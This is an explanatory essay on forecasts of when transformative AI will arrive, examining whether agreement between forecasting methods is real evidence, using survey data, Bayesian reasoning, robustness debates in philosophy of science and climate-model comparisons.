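# Whether forecasts of transformative AI timing can be trusted when different methods give the same date

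## What forecasts of AI timing predict and how they are made

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since at least the 1980s. Published dates now range from 2027 into the next century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they often forecast different things.

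Nobody can check a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive until the predicted date, so forecasters often treat agreement between methods as a reason to trust it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It derived a date from each of three measurements: the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. The three dates were close together. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote that the methods had given "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident as a result.

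The three methods may agree because three kinds of evidence support the same date. But the group may also have built in the agreement unintentionally, since the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and each method feeds the same larger model. Which explanation is right depends on what goes into each method and exactly which event it dates.

### A date is one point on a curve

Forecasters usually spread probability over many years and then report one or two points from that distribution. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, spreads another 35% thinly over the following three decades, and leaves 10% for "after 2060 or never". The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, falls in 2030, because the probabilities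 add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. The middle 80% of the probability runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2060. The forecast has no average date, because some of the probability is on "never".

Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape, because a milestone can arrive very late but cannot arrive earlier than today. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the median for automated coding at mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 90% chance by 2085, more than fifty years after it. In the same document, Kokotajlo kept the median that the group's model gave him and widened the curve in both directions. Forecasters with the same median can therefore give quite different odds for next year.

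Confusing the mode with the median has already led to misleading news reports. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described, with dates, how superhuman AI might arrive. The year in the title was their mode; Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. The group objected in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Its medians had moved later, but by less than that comparison implied. The newspapers had also used a third kind of number, the date a model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of many runs in which the inputs vary.

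### Five families of method

The oldest family starts from the computation AI would need. The forecaster estimates a requirement, projects how fast the supply will grow, and reads off the year in which supply meets requirement. If the requirement is $C^*$, today's supply is $C_0$ and supply multiplies by $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log(C^*/C_0)}{\log g}.$$

The date depends on the logarithm of the computation required, so large errors in the requirement cause modest errors in the date. If supply grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error moves the date by three years. Hans Moravec, an early forecaster of this type, based the requirement on the number of operations the human brain performs per second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report instead estimated how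 much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computation ("effective compute"). Tom Davidson then added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. His model gave 2040 with his chosen settings, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing and algorithms.

Trend extrapolation uses direct measurements of AI systems instead of estimates about the brain. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizons until it crosses a length that seems to correspond to the milestone. Forecasters can extrapolate revenue in the same way. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project took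 leading AI companies' revenue to be about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and asked when it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. That is a 5,000-fold rise, so the formula above gives six years, or the end of 2031.

The threshold and the shape of the curve are much less certain than the measurements. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough for full automation of coding or whether it would take a horizon of a hundred years. When he replaced a curve that steepens over time with a plain exponential, his date moved five years later, to 2034. Fitting a plain exponential to the faster recent trend gave 2030.

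Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. The largest survey, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers contacted everyone they could find who had published at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those with working addresses. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the median of the average. They warn that their respondents know AI research but may lack general forecasting skill.

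Tournaments and standing panels use fewer people, question them more often, and recruit some of them for their forecasting record. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for example, questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, alongside superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Panels can combine long-range questions with short-range ones whose answers will soon be known. On short-range questions about AI, superforecasters have lately expected the slowest progress and AI experts have done somewhat better, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But accuracy on short-range questions does not establish which long-range date is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports similar scores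 for people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later.

The last family of methods starts with a story that has dates in it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Writers turn such a story into a forecast by later checking whether events are following roughly the same path, estimating how fast they are moving compared with the story, and stretching the remaining dates to match. At 75% speed, something the story places two years after its start arrives after two years and eight months. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the speed at 70–90%, depending on which quantities it counted and how it combined them. It also recorded errors that adjusting the speed cannot fix, such as a predicted consolidation of China's AI projects that had apparently not happened.

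All five methods depend on judgment. The AI Futures Project states that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Forecasters then adjust the results. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he could not yet identify. When one person uses two methods, that person's hunches can affect both forecasts.

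### Equal years, different events

Forecasters use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for almost any AI that can do most of what people do. METR also lists purely economic definitions, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. More careful forecasters define narrower milestones, which differ widely in what they require.

| Milestone | What has to be true | What kind of fact it is |
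|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding inside one company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Research inside one company |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | One AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work | Ability |
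| AGI, as LEAP defines it | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor | Ability and price |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability and price, physical work included |
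| Transformative AI | AI changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effect on society |

An AC could exist for months before anyone outside the company knew, while transformative AI could hardly go unnoticed. Forecasters also dispute how long the steps between them would take. In December 2025 Lifland thought it 60% likely that AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything would follow an AC within three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen. So two forecasters probably disagree if one gives 2032 for an AC and the other gives 2032 for transformative AI.

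Published forecasts include two coincidences of this sort. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050 for transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts on LEAP, questioned in April and May 2026, also gave a median of 2050, but for AGI as defined in the table. The superforecasters on the same panel gave 2047, the same year that AI Impacts respondents gave in 2023 for HLMI. But HLMI is far more demanding than LEAP's AGI. It includes plumbing and surgery, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP's definition allows an AI to cost five times as much. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 should expect LEAP's AGI sooner, perhaps much sooner, so the two groups disagree even though they gave the same year.

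Even within LEAP, the definition of the event varies. The panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so they were forecasting opinion as well as technology. A footnote on the institute's page instead describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

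In the same survey wave, the experts also forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks as level 8 and agriculture as level 9. On average they gave 35% to level 9 or above, which is close to the definition of transformative AI, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35% is based on averages and the 20% on medians, and a few large answers tend to pull averages up. The two forecasts may also be consistent, if AI that falls short of LEAP's definition of AGI could still transform the economy. Either way, the panel's date for "powerful AI" depends on which question is used.

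### Forecasts with a condition attached

The 20% in that comparison is calculated from LEAP's forecast, which is conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that the panel would recognize AGI before 2100, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, around 2057. That date is only a rough estimate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, but "AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel believes.

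The shortest forecasts depend more on whether AI development is deliberately slowed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their group, the AI Futures Project, made this its general rule only in August 2026, when it announced that its dates would describe a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group thinks a conditional date is more informative than one that also depends on guessing what governments will do.

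Assuming that nobody slows down is defensible because it separates a technical question from a political one, but it makes the date conditional, not a prediction of what will happen. A forecaster might give an SAR a 60% chance by some year if nobody slows down and 10% if governments intervene, and think intervention 40% likely. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%, so the median moves past that year although the forecaster's view of the technology has not changed. The condition could fail here, since Lifland and colleagues themselves urge the industry to pause or substantially slow down. If companies do so and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

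### How the wording of a survey moves its date

The AI Impacts surveys provide the clearest measurement of how much a question's wording can change the answer. Besides HLMI, the researchers asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close.

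| Survey year | Median, HLMI | Median, full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different participants answered the two questions, so individuals were not contradicting themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people got the HLMI question and 774 got the one about labor. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and a gap of about seventy years or more has appeared three times, so the difference between the questions must account for most of it.

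Grace and colleagues do not know why the labor question drew later dates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labor question came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and thinking through hard cases may have led people to give later dates. The jobs they named most often fell under "Computer and Mathematical". In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought of occupations, or may have read the labor question as being about adoption despite the instruction. That misreading is easy to make, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes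 full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's wording rules out the deployment requirement.

A subtler change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed numbers of years. Those who named years put the 50% point at 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave chances put it at 2057, 34 years away. The researchers have no evidence about which format is more accurate and weight them equally. The well-known 2047 forecast therefore combines the two results, and different weights would have produced a different year.

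Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projected that pace forward. The median was 19 years, close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI but far from the 93 years that the same pool of researchers gave for full automation of labor. The 19-year and 24-year figures were produced by different methods, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both came from that pool in the same month.

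Comparing survey rounds is safer than trusting any single date, because the wording stays nearly the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. That change is too large to be chance, and recruiting from more venues did not cause it, since researchers from the old and new venues held similar views. Still, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, so respondents revised their forecasts for AI doing all tasks far more than their forecasts for individual ones.

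No newer round of the survey has appeared. Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). But in early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 figures as the latest from a large expert survey. A model that gives a date near 2047 therefore matches what AI researchers thought in October 2023, under one of the two definitions.

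## When agreement between methods is evidence

When several methods give nearly the same date for an event, they may all be accurate, or they may agree because they share something, such as a dataset or one forecaster's hunch. Inaccurate methods can also agree by chance. How strongly the agreement supports the date depends on how probable each explanation was beforehand and how often each would produce dates that close.

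Forecasting methods are independent, in the sense used here, if knowing one method's error doesn't help predict another's. Two good thermometers in one room give almost the same reading because both respond to the temperature, but their errors are independent if learning that one reads half a degree high doesn't help predict the other's error. Accurate forecasting methods should also agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are dependent.

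### Three explanations for one agreement

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation for the agreement. A forecaster multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the chance that it would produce close agreement, then divides by the sum of these products across all the explanations. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of close agreement | Product | Probability after agreement |
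|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and independent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Noisy and independent | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Dependent | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Agreement nearly rules out luck as an explanation. But about five-sixths of the probability removed from luck shifts to dependence between the methods, and the probability that the methods are accurate rises only from 0.20 to 0.26. Dependent methods agree more often than accurate ones, so agreement always makes dependence more likely relative to accuracy.

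Now suppose the forecaster has examined the methods and found that they share almost nothing. The prior for dependence is 0.05, and the remaining 0.95 splits between accuracy and noise in the same one-to-two ratio, giving 0.32 for accuracy and 0.63 for noise. The same agreement now raises the probability of accuracy to 0.73 and that of dependence to 0.15. The dates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the forecaster knew about the methods before comparing their dates. With the chances of agreement assumed here, agreement makes "accurate and independent" less likely if the prior for dependence exceeds about 0.65.

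The result holds even if the guess that dependent methods agree 80% of the time is too high. If they agree 60% of the time, as accurate methods do, agreement still raises the probability that the methods are accurate only from 0.20 to 0.32. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy, because disagreement would have lowered that probability to 0.15 and made noise the most likely explanation, at 0.70.

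Dependent methods can still give the right date if what they share is right, so a 70% chance of dependence is also not a 70% chance that the date is wrong. If the methods are dependent, the date they agree on deserves about as much trust as a date from a single method.

Close agreement between methods is informative only because forecasters do not know how accurate the methods are. Such agreement suggests that the methods are more accurate than feared, though dependence between them can also produce it. If forecasters already knew how large the methods' errors typically were, agreement would not make the average of the dates more reliable. For independent errors that follow a bell curve of known width, the average of the estimates is statistically independent of their spread, so three estimates that happen to lie close together have an average no nearer the truth, on the whole, than three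 that lie far apart.

### How many methods there really are

Dependence comes in degrees, and a standard formula converts a number of partly dependent methods into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose each of $n$ methods has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of its typical size, and suppose the errors of any two methods have correlation $r$. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, of the average error is a sum over every pairing of methods. Each of the $n$ methods paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ other pairings contributes $r\sigma^2$:

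$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

Independent methods would give $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of methods is therefore the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation of errors | 3 methods count as | 10 methods count as | Unlimited methods count as |
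|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Three methods whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 1.15 independent methods, and adding more methods with the same correlation would never bring the total above 1.25. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources with any joint distribution of errors, especially bell-curve errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly, so collecting more methods can soon stop helping.

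Splitting each error into two parts shows why. One part is common to all the methods and the other belongs to one method alone. If the common part makes up a share $r$ of the variance, the variance of the average is

$$r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more methods reduces the error specific to each method, but not the error they share. If each method's error has a standard deviation of two years and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, one method has a typical error of 2 years, the average of three has 1.86 years, and the average of a million has 1.79.

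Shared information is an obvious source of common error, and Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) treats experts whose opinions are dependent for that reason. If two analysts each average ten measurements and share eight of them, their errors correlate at 0.8. Together they have twelve distinct measurements, not twenty, and averaging their two answers gives the precision of about eleven.

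Shared error also makes the methods look more accurate than they are. It moves every date by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. With the same two-year errors and a correlation of 0.8, the three dates scatter as if each method had a standard deviation of only 0.89 years. If a reader treated that scatter as the whole error and assumed the methods were independent, they would estimate the error of the average at about half a year. The actual error is 1.86 years, 3.6 times as large.

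The weakness of this calculation is that nobody can measure $r$, the correlation between the errors of transformative AI forecasts, because the true dates are still unknown. Forecasters have to judge it from what goes into the methods, or from errors on shorter-range questions. The formula also assumes that every pair of methods is equally correlated, which will rarely be exactly true. The table is still useful as a rough guide. It shows that a correlation of 0.5, which seems modest for methods run by the same people, reduces three methods to an effective 1.5.

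### Agreement that is too close

Agreement can be closer than independent methods of known quality should produce. Suppose three independent methods err along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. For a window $w$ much shorter than $\sigma$, the chance that all three dates fall within $w$ of each other is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2\pi}\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

The ratio is squared because both other dates have to fall near the first. With a six-month window, the chance is about 1.7%.

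Such a result needs another explanation, and there are at least two. If each method's standard deviation were six months instead of two years, the chance of such a result would be 24%. If the standard deviation were two years but the errors correlated at 0.95, it would be 29%. The dates alone barely distinguish these two cases. Choosing between them means judging, on other grounds, whether it is more believable that three methods can each date an unprecedented event to within months or that they share a source of error.

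Tighter agreement strengthens the suspicion. Three dates within four years of each other would be unremarkable, since independent methods with two-year errors manage that 67% of the time and nearly identical ones almost always do. The odds in favor of dependence grow by a factor of 1.5. Within six months, the comparison is 1.7% against 29%, a factor of 17. (The window should be chosen before the dates are known. Anyone who draws it tightly around three dates already on the table will find that almost any agreement looks improbable.)

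The test needs a $\sigma$ that measures how far apart the methods' medians should fall, and a method's stated uncertainty usually doesn't measure that. Two actuaries estimating when a particular 40-year-old will die might both give a median age of 83, with a range of several decades. Their agreement would not be suspicious. The range is wide because individual lifespans vary, but that variation doesn't move the medians, which both actuaries take from good data on many people. An AI forecast likewise has a wide range partly because events could unfold in many ways, and two methods can allow for the same chance events without producing different medians. Lifland's range of more than fifty years for automated coding is therefore little help in judging how far another method's median should fall from his.

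How much agreement counts as evidence depends on how far each method's median would move if another competent team rebuilt the method with its own data and choices. This movement can exceed the method's stated range if the method treats a disputed assumption as settled. It seems to be large, since a change of curve shifted Kokotajlo's forecast by five years and the two AI Impacts question formats gave answers 17 years apart. If the standard deviation were five years, three independent methods would fall within six months of each other only about 0.3% of the time. The medians would scatter much less if one forecaster always chose the same curve, but the methods would then share that choice as an input.

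### The paradox of unanimity

Adding more witnesses who agree can lower confidence in what they say. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Too good to be true* for police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. They used rates from experiments with staged crimes, in which witnesses picked the suspect 52% of the time when the suspect was guilty and about 13% of the time when the suspect was innocent. They then assumed that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that every witness in a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

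If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79%, and three raise it to 94%. Further unanimous identifications lower it, to 88% with five, 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen, which is barely above the starting 50%. Honest witnesses should fail to identify a guilty suspect about half the time, so thirteen unanimous identifications are far more likely to come from a biased parade. Even if bias affects only one parade in 10,000, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten identifications are weaker evidence than three.

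Gunn and colleagues connect the result to an ancient Jewish rule that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to convict. Their calculation shows that such a rule could reduce wrongful convictions. That may not have been its purpose, because the Talmud's stated reason is that sentencing must wait a day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defense.

The paradox is weaker for AI forecasts than for identity parades. There are usually three or four methods rather than thirteen witnesses, so suspicion comes more from how close the dates are than from how many there are. A biased parade also produces the same answer whatever the truth, and few forecasting methods are that biased. The closest parallel is fixed-answer bias, a method's tendency to return about the same date whatever the evidence. By contrast, a dataset shared by several methods may be informative.

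Another example from the same paper covers that case. A laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element that would show it came from Britain, but a few potters added the element to their clay, which makes the test useless on their pots. As positive results pile up, the probability of British origin rises and then sinks back to 50%. If the test still works a little on those pots, confidence falls at first and then recovers, because enough results from even a poor test are convincing. Likewise, forecasts that share a source deserve as much confidence as that source deserves by itself. The paradox is a reason to stop counting the methods separately, but it is a reason to ignore their date only in the extreme case where the shared source is uninformative.

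### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science call a result robust if different methods or models produce it, and they have argued for decades about whether robustness is evidence. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, traces the best-known early discussion to the population biologist Richard Levins. In 1966 Levins asked how a biologist can tell whether a result comes from the essentials of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If they all give the result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In a standard example, many different models of predators and prey produce the Volterra principle, which holds that a poison that kills both will leave more prey and fewer predators.

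William Wimsatt expressed the idea mathematically. If each of $n$ methods independently misleads with probability $p$, the chance that all of them mislead is $p^n$. Three methods that each fail 30% of the time all fail together only 2.7% of the time. The chance that they agree on a wrong date is smaller still, since all three would have to fail and also give the same date. But if there is even a 10% chance that something misleads every method at once, the chance that all fail is at least 10%, however many methods there are.

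Computer security provides an extreme case. Programs often check whether a number is prime with a randomized test, each run of which wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After 64 runs, the calculated risk of error is at most $2^{-128}$, which is effectively zero. But all the runs use the same computer, and more runs don't help if a memory error has flipped the one bit that makes the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimated that this possibility raises the real risk by a factor of more than $2^{80}$.

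*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) challenges the basis of the argument. *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) sets out their reasoning as three cases. If one of the models is known to be true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If all the models are known to be false, their agreement does not make the result true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, agreement proves nothing. Schupbach reports the further objection that models built around a common assumption cannot be independent, so Levins's own method rules out the independence that his slogan requires.

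The three cases concern proof, which is too high a standard for forecasting, because evidence can make a date more probable without proving it. The objection that the methods share an assumption is much harder to answer.

In reply, Levins changed what agreement is supposed to support. If shared assumptions $C$ give the result in combination with each of the differing simplifications $V_1, V_2, V_3$ and so on, and these simplifications cover all the reasonable alternatives, then $C$ alone is enough to give the result. Agreement therefore shows what follows from the shared assumptions, while observation has to establish whether they are true. This seems correct, and it applies to some agreement between AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's three dates of August 2026 all rely on one larger model, so their closeness suggests that the choice of measurement matters little given that model, but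 Levins's argument provides no support for the model itself.

Disagreement between methods is useful in the same way, because it identifies an assumption the answer depends on. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes several roles for the practice, including the value of failing to find robustness.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks the search for independence was a mistake. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected something peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, which counted against a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could argue that the only remaining explanation was the hidden motion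 of the liquid itself.

These experiments were far from independent. Most used the same apparatus, so a problem that affected one would probably have affected the next. They were persuasive because each ruled out a particular rival explanation. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favored explanation makes agreement very likely while a surviving rival makes disagreement very likely, even if the method resembles the earlier ones in every other respect.

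When AI forecasts agree, the favored explanation might be that the evidence points to one date, and the rival might be that one person chose all the inputs. If the two start at even odds, a fourth method with inputs from the same person would barely change them, because it would probably agree under either explanation. Agreement is stronger evidence if an outsider chooses the inputs without seeing the earlier dates. If agreement then has a 60% chance under the favored explanation and a 10% chance under the rival, it raises the probability of the favored explanation from 50% to 86%. Blinded analysis uses the same logic by having people fix their choices before they can see the result.

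That example also shows that Schupbach's approach is consistent with the formula for the effective number of methods. The formula measures how much averaging reduces error across all possible causes, and by that measure a closely related method adds almost nothing. The same method can still be decisive about one suspected cause. However, Schupbach's approach rules out only the rival explanations somebody has thought of. If an outsider used the same METR data, or had absorbed the same expectations from other forecasters' writing, their agreement would not rule out the shared data or expectations as the explanation.

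Margherita Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for Brownian motion but doubts that it applies to models. Moving molecules can cause pollen to move, but a fact about the world cannot by itself cause a computer model to produce a number. An explanation of why two models agree must also include that both are adequate for the purpose, and not by luck. Harris argues that this fails if the models make incompatible assumptions. If the difference matters, at most one model can be adequate, and if it doesn't, the models were bound to agree and the second one tests nothing.

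In an imaginary Room A, only one person saw a murder, and the others can only guess who did it. If people in the room agree on a name without colluding, that is good evidence, because the real witness is probably among those who agree. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all have committed to giving the same name, so their agreement is worthless as evidence. Harris points out that Schupbach's account cannot explain why agreement in Room A is good evidence, since it is impossible that everyone there was a witness.

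Harris then considers an investigator who does not know which room it is, and concludes that Schupbach's conditions still cannot be met. That may be right, but ordinary probability handles the case well. Suppose there are five suspects and two people in the room, and the investigator thinks each room equally likely. In Room A, one person is the witness and the other guesses at random. In Room B, there is an even chance that both are witnesses, and if they are not, they both give the same randomly guessed name. The first person's answer is then 60% likely to be right in either room. If the second person gives the same name, Room B becomes 83% likely, because its occupants always agree and those in Room A agree only one time in five. The chance that the named suspect is guilty therefore rises only from 60% to 67%, whereas an investigator who knew it was Room A would be certain.

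Agreement between several methods of forecasting when transformative AI will arrive would be strong evidence if the methods could have given different dates. But the fact that they agree makes it more likely that they couldn't have.

### The example of climate models

Climate science has faced this problem for longer, with far more models. Schupbach cites *What Does It Mean When Climate Models Agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010), whose rough survey of six leading climate journals found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence. Pirtle and colleagues object that researchers commonly treat the models as independent despite many reasons to think otherwise, and that the field had no systematic way to check.

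In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) considered three things that such agreement might do: show that a prediction is likely to be true, justify a significant increase in confidence, or make a claim to have evidence more secure. Parker looked for the conditions under which each inference would work and concluded that climate modeling did not meet them. This conclusion concerns only what agreement adds, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for warming from physics and temperature records. Lloyd, whom Schupbach also discusses, draws a more positive lesson from 14 climate models that all treat greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming. But Lloyd's argument has the same structure as Levins's reply, and its strength depends on how well other evidence supports the part that the models share.

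Corey Dethier thinks Parker is generally right but allows an exception. Agreement is a more plausible sign of support when only one of the hypotheses can be true, but an unreliable one when they overlap, as ranges often do. For example, three methods that all give 2034 agree that a milestone will arrive before 2035, yet their results should make someone who had expected it in 2028 less confident that it will arrive before 2035.

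A field can improve without its results converging. In *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*, Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) write that the spread of model results has not narrowed across successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the models have clearly improved. They argue that when scientists intend to average the results of a group of models, keeping the models independent matters more than bringing their results closer together.

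## Forecasts thirty years ahead and the Biological Anchors report

Forecasters may agree on a date because each of them puts AI the same comfortable distance away. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the half-joking claim that anyone who forecasts strong AI (AI with roughly human abilities) will put it thirty years after the day of the forecast. If that were true, forecasts would show fixed-answer bias in its purest form. Any two made in the same year would match, and the match would be worthless as evidence.

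People usually trace the law to a speech that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave for NASA in 1993. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and cited Platt, but only for the remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. The stricter version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued about these dates since the 1990s. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky suspected that Vinge had chosen the thirty-year figure as a self-deprecating joke, and took Vinge's real forecast to be the range given later in the speech, 2005 to 2030.

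Yudkowsky's first example is Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, which they did in 2008. He is usually said to have therefore predicted strong AI for about 2010, 22 years ahead, but several readers objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that 2010 was only a date for hardware. Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, read this as a forecast of large effects between those years. Another reader pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", and Kokotajlo found a passage in which machines surpass people within 50 years. Moravec's forecast was therefore for 22, 40 or 50 years ahead, depending on which sentence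 counts as the forecast.

Other early forecasts are about as scattered. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, gave no date in a 1957 talk, but Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds work on AI safety, thought he seemed to expect very general AI within a few decades. Yudkowsky, at nineteen, gave 2020 as the most realistic date, which was then 21 years away. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

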